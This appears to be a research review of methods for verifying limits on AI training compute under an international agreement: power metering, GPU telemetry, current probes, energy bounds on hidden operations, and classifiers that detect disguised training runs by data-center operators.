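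Some sites are also adding large batteries. Nvidia's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* recommends them to absorb the power swings that remain after smoothing in the racks. They can also keep a site running through a grid fault and help it get a grid connection sooner. Few have operated long enough to show how well they work. A verifier can't treat a battery as a sign of cheating, because an operator who follows the grid's rules may well have one.

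### Where to put a second meter

A second meter between the storage and the chips would measure the load before smoothing, so the training line would be visible again. A meter on the storage would also work, because a battery has to charge and discharge once a second to flatten a one-second cycle, and the line shows up in the battery's power flow.

How much access the second meter requires depends on where the storage is. If the storage is a large battery beside the building, the meter can stay outside the computer halls. Nvidia's capacitors are inside the rack's power supply, so a meter between them and the chips has to be inside the rack too. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks, and few operators would want a foreign inspector's instruments in all of them.

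The verifier may need meters in only some of the racks. In a synchronised training run, every participating rack has the same rhythm, so a meter in any one of them could detect it. If a run used a tenth of the racks, 44 meters in randomly chosen racks would have a 99% chance of including at least one that took part. This works only if the operator doesn't know which racks have meters or can't move work away from them. The agreement would also have to give the verifier access to the racks.

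## How much undeclared computing a power reading leaves possible

A steady rhythm in a site's power draw may point to training, but it is little help in estimating the total number of operations, which the draft agreement limits. Energy is the natural measure because every operation uses some. A battery can flatten the power draw, but it can't reduce the total energy the chips use.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described how power meters could support compute accounting. The verifier would multiply the energy a chip used by the operations it performs per joule, then compare the result with the operator's declaration. Baker and colleagues warned that operations per joule are hard to infer, but thought the error might be small for a known workload.

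In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computing an operator could hide within that error on Nvidia's A100, the data-center chip that preceded the H100. In the worst case, an operator could hide work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform at full speed in the number format the operator declared.

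### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

A chip does arithmetic with billions of switches, and each flip uses energy. The energy an operation uses therefore depends on how many switches flip, how much circuitry they drive and at what voltage. Kimpson and colleagues group these influences into four factors, and a power meter measures none of them.

The largest source of uncertainty is the number format. A 32-bit multiplication uses much more circuitry than an 8-bit one, and on the A100 the most energy-intensive format used 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least.

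Data values changed energy use by a factor of 1.88, because multiplying varied numbers flips many more switches than multiplying zeros. Newer chips behave the same way. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that an H800, a version of the H100 made for China, drew less than 200 watts on zeros but quickly reached its 350-watt limit on random numbers. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found differences of up to 100 watts between constant and random data on the H100 and H200.

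Memory use made only a 4% difference in these tests, because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect when memory speed limits the work, as in decode.

Voltage is the last factor. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The researchers could not set the clock speed on the computing cluster, so they estimated this factor at about 1.5 from general knowledge of chips.

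Across all the measured combinations, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A thousand joules could therefore power anywhere from 51 trillion to 1,270 trillion operations. Many different workloads produce the same power reading, so the verifier can't derive a single amount of computing from it.

Even a perfect count of operations could mislead a verifier, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier comparing the two figures might suspect hidden work where there was none. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by counting every operation the chip executes, so the operator would have to include the repeats in the declaration.

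### Spare energy and spare time

Suppose a verifier watches one chip for a fixed period. The meter gives the total energy, and the operator declares how many operations the chip performed. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran, which the verifier would have to confirm separately. The total then has three parts:

energy = r × D + q × H + overhead

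- D is the number of declared operations, and r is their average energy cost.
- H is the number of hidden operations, and q is their average energy cost.
- The overhead is the energy the chip uses apart from arithmetic, including what it draws when idle.

The verifier knows the total and D, but knows r and the overhead only within a range. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds the most that honest work could have used, which is D operations at the highest energy per operation, rₘₐₓ, plus the highest overhead. With a lower threshold, it could accuse an operator whose honest work happened to use a lot of energy.

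This tolerance leaves room for hidden work. If the declared operations really cost the minimum, rₘᵢₙ, and the overhead is at its lowest, the chip has spare energy:

spare energy = (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ) × D + range of the overhead

Dividing the spare energy by the lowest possible value of q gives the largest number of hidden operations it can pay for. Kimpson and colleagues express that number as a share of the chip's declared capacity, which turns the energy limit into s·h + b:

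- h is the declared work as a share of capacity.
- s = (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ) / q. It measures how much hidden work each unit of declared work can cover for.
- b = overhead range in watts / (q × F), where F is the chip's top speed in the declared format. It is the hidden work that uncertainty about the overhead allows.

Time sets a second limit. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for hidden work. Hidden work may run in a faster number format, with a top speed γ times that of the declared work's format, so it can't exceed (1 − h)·γ.

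Both limits apply at once, so the bound β is the smaller of the two:

β(h) = min[ s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ ]

More declared work means more uncertainty about energy but less free time. The worst case for the verifier comes where the two limits are equal:

worst-case β = γ(s + b) / (s + γ), at h = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

### The bound for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy an A100 used to multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI. Declared work in 16-bit format used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. This range assumes that the verifier has confirmed the format. Without that check, the range would be so wide that the energy limit would hardly matter.

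To estimate how much energy hidden work uses, researchers added increasing amounts of 8-bit arithmetic to a ten-second period and measured the extra energy. Each added operation used about 0.53 picojoules, with a lower confidence limit of 0.51. An idle chip drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had been doing. Allowing for a 5% meter error widened that range from 33.3 to 41.2 watts. The A100's published top speeds are 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit and 624 trillion at 8-bit, so γ, the ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed, is 2.

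These figures give s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.14. The trillions and trillionths cancel, so the overhead term b is 41.2 / (0.51 × 312), or about 0.26. The table shows how the bound changes with declared use.

| Declared use (h) | Limit from spare energy | Limit from spare time | Bound (β) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
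| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The worst case can be checked over one second. At 42% declared use, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations, which could use either 144 or 287 joules. The difference of 143 joules, plus 41 from the overhead, leaves 184 joules unexplained. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The remaining 58% of the second is just long enough to run them at 8-bit speed.

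Some of these assumptions favour the operator. The researchers' own programs ran 8-bit work only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, and using these measured speeds lowers the worst case to 0.91.

Other evidence suggests that the bound may be too low. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture* includes a test in which an A100 repeated a single 8-bit instruction and performed 3.41 trillion operations per joule, or 0.29 picojoules per operation, even with idle power included. Putting 0.29 into the formula raises the worst case to about 1.5. The loop does no useful work, but it shows that the chip can use less than 0.51 picojoules per operation.

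### How much a test actually hid

The bound assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible, which may be impossible in a single real run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much work they could hide in practice. On another A100, they compared honest ten-second runs with runs that did the same amount of declared work plus some hidden work. The runs with hidden work passed the verifier's energy test each time.

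With declared work at 10% of capacity, the chip could run undeclared work at another 19% without triggering the alarm. The undeclared share rose to 29% with declared work at 15%, and to 41% with declared work at 21.6%, where the formula would allow 72%. The worst case for this chip and this check is therefore between 41% and the calculated 116%, if the measured ranges for energy use are right. In the 41% test, one repeat came within 0.9% of the alarm level.

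The amount of training an operator could hide is below 0.41, because the hidden operations in the test used only 0.54 picojoules each, about the same as multiplying zeros. When the researchers ran a layer of a real language model, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. At that rate, the same energy would be enough for useful work equal to only about 9% of capacity.

The test also left most of the chip's capacity without declared work. A verifier couldn't treat that alone as suspicious, because honest decoding leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle too.

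### What further information would rule out

A verifier who knows more than the power reading can narrow the bound. Kimpson and colleagues add information in steps, and each row includes the information from the rows above it. The last column multiplies their single-chip figures out to a year of operation. It gives the number of A100s whose combined hidden capacity could reach 10^24 operations, the draft agreement's ceiling.

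| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β | A100s that could hide 10^24 operations in a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 90 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 300 |
| Hidden work costs as much as a real language-model layer | 0.071 | 1,400 |
| The chip was never in its lowest idle state | 0.059 | 1,700 |

A verifier can narrow the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules by re-running the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy. It then knows roughly how much energy that work should have used, and the remaining uncertainty is the difference between its hardware and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules, which gives a bound of 0.34 on undeclared computing. Their measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% or 3%, but they did not compare different kinds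 of chip. A difference of 0.2 picojoules would raise the bound to 0.54.

Re-running the work isn't yet deployable as a check, because the verifier must also know the clock speed at which the operator ran it. Without the clock speed, the uncertainty about voltage remains and the bound stays near 1, so the re-run adds almost nothing. In principle, the chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier can trust, the site could fix the speed by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could measure it from radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready for use.

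*Kraken* (2026) describes an early test that shows one difficulty with antennas. At 25 and 100 centimetres from a single gaming graphics card, the signal at the processor's clock frequency was much weaker than the signal from the card's memory. A data hall, by contrast, has thousands of chips close together.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 assumes that the hidden work is useful. It comes from replacing the energy used to multiply zeros with the energy used to run a language model. The 2.53-picojoule figure comes from one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, processing real text in 8-bit format. Kimpson and colleagues measured two configurations and do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy. The layer was also doing inference, so the figure is only indirect evidence about the energy used by hidden training.

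In the same measurement, both configurations used more energy per operation than the 2.19 picojoules that the first test allows for declared work. If a verifier set its threshold from plain matrix multiplications, a site running only the inference it declared might exceed it. To avoid such false positives, the verifier would first have to measure the kind of work the operator declares.

The lowest idle reading came from a chip with no program loaded. A chip that works throughout the period can't be in that state, so Kimpson and colleagues exclude the reading. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 watts to 31.3 and lowers the bound on undeclared computing from 0.071 to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the bound. A trusted on-site reading of the overhead would reduce the bound to 0.030.

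Idle power also varies between chips. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) measured about 80 watts on one A100 and 105 on another, each with a program loaded but no work to do. That difference of about 25 watts would span most of the 31.3-watt range, so a verifier might have to measure each chip separately.

If nobody could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers, any hidden training would have to use a 16-bit format. Each hidden operation would then use at least 0.76 picojoules, and hidden operations would run no faster than declared ones. This lowers the first figure in the table from 1.16 to 0.66, and the second from 0.34 to 0.23.

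The assumption is reasonable for an A100 but weaker for newer chips, which support other low-precision formats. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format, with results close to those of 8-bit training. At the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token, that run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, not far below the draft agreement's ceiling. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) found that some layers still need higher precision.

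### From one chip to a whole site

Even the tightest bound in the table is too loose for a large site. If it applied equally to 10,000 A100s, their operator could hide nearly 6 × 10^24 operations in a year, about six times the draft agreement's ceiling.

This multiplication is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the formula to a whole site. An operator can spread declared work across the chips in many ways, and each chip has its own spare energy and time. Shared cooling and power supplies add further uncertainty. How to combine these factors into a single bound is an open question.

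The measurements also cover only one type of chip, the A100. Some of the formula's inputs are easy to update for other chips, but someone would still have to measure their energy use. For Nvidia's newer B200, *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists top speeds of 4.5 quadrillion operations a second at 8-bit and 2.25 quadrillion at 16-bit, so γ is again 2 for those formats. The A100's clock speed hardly varied during the main tests, so an operator free to change it might hide more computing than the bound allows.

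The energy readings also came from the A100's own sensors, which a verifier would have no reason to trust at an operator's site. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the energy counter, and the 5% allowance comes from its documentation for much older chips. An external meter would also record power supply losses and perhaps cooling energy, both of which would widen the overhead range.

Baker and colleagues describe a tradeoff in where to put the meters. A few ordinary electricity meters can cover a whole data center, but the verifier must then subtract the energy used by other processors, network equipment and cooling. Metering each chip removes most of the error this introduces, but may require changes to the design of thousands of servers.

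A simple clip-on sensor may not be enough for this method, which needs an energy total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a probe attached to the supply cable of an H200. The probe records changes in current but doesn't measure voltage, so it can't provide that total.

The total also discards information. A chip can't change its power or clock speed arbitrarily from one moment to the next, and Kimpson and colleagues think modeling those constraints could extract more information from a detailed power record. They also recommend combining power with other measurements. Clock speed would be the most useful addition, and chips already report it, but the operator controls the chips that produce those reports.

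## Recognising training from readings taken at the processor

No single reading in a chip's telemetry, including clock speed, identifies training. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) found that a server with eight H100s drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model and 7.97 kilowatts during a stress test that only multiplied matrices.

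Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, is not a reliable sign of training either. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) found that 101 of the 286 set-ups they tried that did no training fell within the range for training. Prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly.

Researchers combine many readings and track how they change over time. They use a classifier, a program that learns from examples which combinations of readings go with which kind of work.

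### How a classifier learns from examples

The researchers start by running known programs and labelling each recording as training, inference or other work. They cut the recordings into short windows, often 30 seconds long, and summarise each window as a list of numbers called features. These might include the average power, how much the power varied, and how strongly it repeated.

Both of the main studies use two random forests in turn, the first to separate AI from other computing and the second to separate training from inference. Each forest is a collection of several hundred decision trees, and each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether power varied by more than 10% during the window. The fitting program chooses the questions that best separate the labelled examples. It builds each tree from a different random selection of examples and features, so the trees make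 different mistakes. To classify a new window, the forest averages the trees' outputs into a score between 0 and 1, and scores above a threshold raise an alarm.

A classifier can do well on the examples used to fit it by memorising them, so researchers hold some examples back for testing. A new recording of a program already in the fitting data is an easier test than a program, chip or disguise that was left out entirely. A verifier at a foreign site would face unfamiliar programs, chips and disguises all at once.

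### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman works at MIRI, the organisation behind the draft agreement, and Tajdari at the University of Virginia. Their classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's standard management software provides:

- power and temperature
- how busy the processor is, and how busy its memory is
- the amount of memory in use
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data flowing to and from the host computer, as two separate readings

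Collecting these readings once a second does not noticeably slow the work. An earlier project classified inference jobs with a detailed profiling tool, which increased their running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, scientific simulation and idle chips.

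In held-out runs, the classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the windows with training and 3.06% of those without. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. A chip that only runs inference fills 2,880 windows of 30 seconds each day, and about 88 would raise false alarms. In the study, 97% of alarms were correct, but most of the runs were training. If only 1% of the windows at a site contained training, about three out of four alarms would be false.

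The power readings also capture less detail than they appear to. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia processors and found that the sensor in the A100 and H100 measured power only 25% of the time. When they repeated one short program on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that the standard power reading is a one-second average, which blurs short phases of work. Readings this slow can't show iterations that repeat every second or a brief optimizer update, so the classifier must rely on slower patterns and on the other signals.

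### New chips, new programs and new disguises

A verifier may not have examples from every type of chip it has to monitor. To see whether the classifier works on an unfamiliar chip, Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and at least 99.4% for the B200.

Classifiers worked less well when fitted to a single chip model. A classifier fitted to one data-center chip was still more than 90% accurate on another, but classifiers fitted to consumer chips were often less than 50% accurate on data-center chips. A verifier would therefore want examples from several data-center chip models. All nine chips came from Nvidia, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work on Google's or Huawei's.

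*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tested whether a program fitted only to power readings from training Llama models on one chip would work for other AI models. The program placed the training of Qwen, another family of language models, close to the Llama examples, and placed inference and the training of an image classifier further away. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary.

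Disguised training was a harder test. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and refitted the classifier with examples of them, ending with 20 families of disguise. Once fitted with examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. They also left each family out of the fitting in turn, to test the classifier on a disguise it had no examples of.

| What was missing from the fit | Result |
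|---|---:|
| One chip model | 99.4–100% accuracy |
| One undisguised program | 97.6% accuracy on average |
| One of 18 ordinary families of disguise | 95.2% detected on average |
| One of two families designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43% and 87% detected |

The classifier did worse on some families than the averages suggest. It caught only 59% of one family from the first round, which needed no knowledge of how the classifier worked. It caught at least 99.6% of every family in which training ran on several chips at once. That is encouraging, because large runs need many chips, but these tests used no more than eight.

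Rahman and Tajdari judge that hiding a frontier run would not be economically viable, but they leave the slowdown from their strongest disguises for future work. Using an external power meter on a desktop computer, they found that the parts of the computer outside the chip drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, and 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises. A meter at the wall socket picks up this extra power, which the chip's own telemetry does not include.

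Rahman and Tajdari also argue that physics gives the verifier an advantage, because training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. But the nine readings don't show how many tokens a chip has processed, so the verifier can't make that comparison directly.

### A probe on the chip's power cable

Telemetry passes through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a current probe around the cable that supplies most of the power to an H200. The probe picks up the changing magnetic field around the cable. It took about 10 million readings a second, compared with one a second for the telemetry.

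Researchers took processor readings from 17 open language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights. They recorded each model running inference and three kinds of training, with ten five-second recordings of each. Recordings of 25 programs unrelated to AI brought the total to 930. The classifier was 97% accurate on models left out when it was fitted, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

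The clearest mark of training was a brief dip in the chip's current during the optimizer update. The chip does much less arithmetic in the update than in the forward and backward passes, and mostly moves weights, gradients and running averages in and out of memory.

A much slower probe would be nearly as accurate. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to 94.6%. At two bytes per reading, the lower rate would cut each chip's data from 1.7 terabytes a day to under 7 gigabytes.

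Two features of the study's design make the 97% result hard to apply to a real site. The researchers chose their settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. In large runs, an iteration can last tens of seconds, so a five-second window could miss the update. A verifier could use longer windows, but the study did not test them. The inference recordings also contained only prefill-like passes and no decoding.

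### What disguise did to detection and speed

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings with four kinds of disguise. A classifier fitted only to the ordinary recordings always caught one kind. It caught 74% to 100% of two others and 30% to 74% of the hardest (95% confidence intervals across the 17 models).

The researchers then added examples of three disguises to the classifier's training data and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each disguise had been the one left out. Detection rose to at least 99% for three of them but was still only 48% to 88% for the hardest.

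That disguise relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Its optimizer updates are short, so they have little effect on features averaged over five seconds. The researchers added a rule that searches each recording for a single dip with the right frequencies, and detection of this disguise rose to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that none of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings would trigger it, but the rule added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

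The four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the loss, so a 100-day run would take 139 to 326 days. The hardest disguise reduced speed by 34% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. It also limits what the model can learn, because most of the model's weights stay fixed. These figures come from small models on a single chip, so the slowdown for a frontier run could be quite different.

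Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their faster probe makes disguise much harder than telemetry does. The results fit that view but don't establish it, because the two studies used different disguises and Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases came from an evader who knew how the classifier worked.

### The classifiers on somebody else's recordings

In both studies, the researchers tested their classifiers on their own recordings. Tom Kimpson tried Gargiulo and Kulp's method on new recordings in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He used the same type of chip and a similar probe to record a small language model with 168 million weights. He then rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data, one fitted only to the ordinary recordings and the other to both the ordinary and the disguised ones.

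The table gives the share of five-second windows that each classifier flagged as training.

| Kimpson's recordings | Fitted to ordinary recordings | Fitted to disguised recordings too |
|---|---:|---:|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training hidden beside inference, first run | 100% | 100% |
| Training hidden beside inference, second run | 0% | 100% |
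| Training hidden beside inference, third run | 100% | 100% |

The classifier trained on more examples of disguised training caught every hidden run, but it also flagged all of the declared prefill. The other classifier raised few false alarms but missed one hidden run completely. This is probably because disguised training resembles inference, so a classifier trained on more examples of it labels more real inference as training.

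The result for prefill is surprising because all of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples resembled prefill. The classifier's training data included this category, but not this model or the program running it.

The test was small, and the prefill windows all came from one run of one model. The rebuilt classifiers were also less accurate than the originals, at about 91% instead of 97% on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, partly because Kimpson used a lower sampling rate and fewer features. Differences in equipment are unlikely to explain everything, though. Kimpson also made 300 recordings to the published design, using the same chip and probe as in his test, and fitted another classifier to them. That classifier also flagged all of the prefill, but only 0.6% of the hidden run that was hardest to detect.

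### False alarms from unfamiliar permitted work

A verifier can filter out scattered errors by waiting for several alarms in a row. This doesn't help when the classifier mistakes a whole type of work for training, because then it gets every window wrong. The evidence of training appears stronger the longer the verifier watches.

Such an error could affect a large part of a site. If a service runs prefill on its own group of chips, a classifier like the second one in the table might flag that whole group all day, even though the operator is only answering customers' questions.

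An overall false-alarm rate can also hide the problem. The second classifier flagged 16.7% of windows across all of Kimpson's declared inference, which passed his preliminary limit of 20%. The rate was that low because he had recorded five times as much decode as prefill. With equal amounts of each, it would have been 50%. A verifier needs a separate false-alarm rate for every kind of permitted work, including kinds that take up little of a site's time.

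Fitting a classifier with examples of the permitted work helps. A classifier that Kimpson fitted on the monitored chip, with prefill among its examples, flagged only 4% of prefill windows, although he had used those same windows to fit it. It still raised three alarms in less than half an hour of declared decode, or about six an hour from one chip, under a rule that required three flagged windows out of five. The recording is too short to give a precise rate, but at this rate 10,000 chips would produce about 60,000 alarms an hour.

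No set of examples will cover everything a data center may legitimately run. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once, the main activity the draft agreement would permit, among the workloads they did not test. Operators also keep introducing new models, software and chips, so a classifier that worked well last year may raise false alarms this year.

More data from large sites would reduce the problem. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* points out that frontier companies probably won't share labelled recordings of their large runs, and that independent researchers, who can label their recordings, have no runs of that size. It proposes that publicly funded projects provide the recordings, starting with the Swiss cluster Alps, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. A verifier could also check whether a chip's readings match the work its operator has declared, instead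 of looking for training in general.

### Distance, access and trust

The sensors differ in how close they must be to the chip and in how much the verifier has to take on trust. The comparison should also include picking up a chip's radio emissions with an antenna, and sending the chip calculations and timing how long they take.

| Method | Distance from the chip | Access the operator must give | What the verifier must trust |
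|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Any, over a network | Software on the operator's computers | The chip and the software that reports its readings |
| Current probe | On the chip's power cable | Entry to the server, and probably regular inspection | That nobody has tampered with the probe |
| Antenna | 25 cm to several metres in tests so far | A place in or near the data hall | That nobody has tampered with the antenna |
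| Timed calculations | Any, over a network | Permission to run calculations on the chip | Assumptions about how fast the chip can answer |

Telemetry is the cheapest of these and reveals little about the operator's business, since the readings contain no weights, data or code. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold only if a hardware mechanism protects the readings.

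Monfared and colleagues propose timed calculations for cases where the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host. The verifier sends the chip a problem that takes a known amount of work to solve but whose answer is easy to check. If the chip is busy with something else, or its memory is full, the answer comes late. A late answer can show that a chip is occupied, but not whether it is training or serving customers. The test also uses power and computing time that the operator could otherwise sell. The researchers describe the results only as rough indications of use.

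With a current probe, the verifier owns the sensor, so the operator can change the reading only by changing the workload itself. But someone has to open the server to attach the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp describe the method as observation without the operator's cooperation, though they acknowledge that it needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Their probe covered a single chip, and neither they nor Kimpson tested one probe on several chips. A site with 10,000 chips would need thousands of probes or, as with rack meters, a secret random sample of chips to probe.

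Antennas could work from further away. *Kraken* tested for signals related to a model's weights from up to a metre away. Xiao, Feng and colleagues worked out the structure of AI models from several metres away, even through walls. Both projects set out to steal information about models, not to detect training. This gives operators a reason to refuse such antennas, because a verifier's antenna that could recognise training might also pick up trade secrets.

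Rahman now plans to add sensors outside the chip because, according to Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, an evader could feed false telemetry to his first classifier. He plans to monitor six consumer graphics cards with a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current probe.

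## Checking work against the operator's declaration

Classifiers struggle with the variety of permitted work. An agreement can make the task easier by requiring the operator to declare what its chips will do. The verifier can then check whether a chip is doing its declared work, instead of whether it is training.

Suppose an operator declares that 800 chips serve one language model and sit idle when there are no customers. The verifier can record the chips in both states and later flag anything that looks different. It doesn't need examples of prohibited training or guesses about how an operator might disguise it. Disguise also becomes harder, because hidden training has to resemble that particular service rather than just look unlike training.

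The approach suits a site whose work changes slowly. A research site that starts new experiments every day would have to update its declaration constantly, and even a serving site would have to tell the verifier before it installed new software.

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into confirming that the declared work happened as described and confirming that the chips did nothing else on a large scale. Sensors outside the chip help mainly with the second task, while logs and repeated calculations help with both.

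### A signature of permitted work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* appears to be the first test of this idea with a sensor outside the chip. In November 2026, Kimpson reported 23.4 hours of readings from a current probe on the supply cable of one H200. During the readings, the chip idled, served a small language model, trained it both openly and under five kinds of disguise, and ran programs unrelated to AI.

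Kimpson fitted a detector to 57 minutes of only the declared work, which was prefill, decode and idling. The detector is an isolation forest, a set of 500 trees that split the recordings at random values of randomly chosen features. A five-second window that differs from the rest ends up alone after only a few splits, so the number of splits is used to score how unusual it is. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in another 28 minutes of declared work from a different day.

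The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training, though it had no examples of any of them. On a separate test day, it flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

Kimpson also ran the detector continuously, set to raise an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The test day contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector caught all of them, though an alarm was already on when 47 began. For the other 141, the median delay before the alarm was 3 seconds.

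The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during that time. At that rate, 10,000 idle chips would raise about 1,200 false alarms an hour. The detector raised no false alarms during the other 28 minutes, when the chip was decoding, but so short a test is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour.

Disguising training by mixing it with inference slows it down. In three of the hidden runs, the two shared a chip, and training was meant to get a quarter, half or three quarters of the chip's time. At those shares, a training run would take between 1.3 and 4 times as long as on a dedicated chip.

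The margin between permitted and hidden work was thin. The detector's threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score from the hardest hidden run was 0.658. None of the disguises was designed to fool this detector, and the recordings did not include the disguise that had worked best against earlier classifiers. The test also covered only one chip and one model. An operator that served many models under changing demand would have to declare far more, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a longer declaration.

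### When the reference recordings are wrong

The detector depends on reference recordings that the verifier makes while the operator controls the chips. Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can fail. In a loud failure, the detector raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier notices the problem. In a silent failure, the detector misses hidden training without raising those alarms.

| Reference recordings | Hidden training | Declared work |
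|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode only | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode in the fit, decode and idle in the threshold recordings | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

Inspectors would soon notice the failure in the second row. If they forgot to record an idle chip, almost every idle chip would set off the alarm.

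The third row is a silent failure caused by a small difference in how the recordings were used. Idling was left out of the fit but included in the recordings used to set the threshold. Idle windows therefore scored as highly unusual and raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. With only decode in the threshold recordings, the threshold would have been 0.569. The verifier would see no alarms and might conclude that the operator was complying.

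Training during the recording session has a similar effect. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, detection of the hardest hidden run fell to zero. When training made up 7% of the data used to fit the detector, the detector no longer flagged any part of a separate full fine-tuning run.

The verifier can look for such failures with a positive control, running known training on the chip and checking whether the monitor flags it. This exposed the monitor in the third row, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It would not have exposed the monitor with 90 seconds of added training, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training even though it missed the hidden run. A useful control therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training does.

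For these reasons the verifier has to witness the recording and be sure that the chip is doing only what the operator says. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is a real warhead. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the verifier temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled recordings. Baker and colleagues propose recording the declared work on the verifier's own chips instead. The operator then has no part in the recording, but the signature has to carry over from the verifier's chips to the operator's.

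Signatures may not carry over easily from one day to another. In a rough check on a single chip, references drawn from about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of windows from the rest of the same run. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions.

An alarm from this detector means the chip is running something undeclared, which may not be training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. It also flagged every window of a run that performed all the steps of training and then discarded the new weights. The scores of hidden training, open training and non-AI programs overlap, so a higher score doesn't make training more likely. An operator who installed new serving software and forgot to declare it could set off the same alarm.

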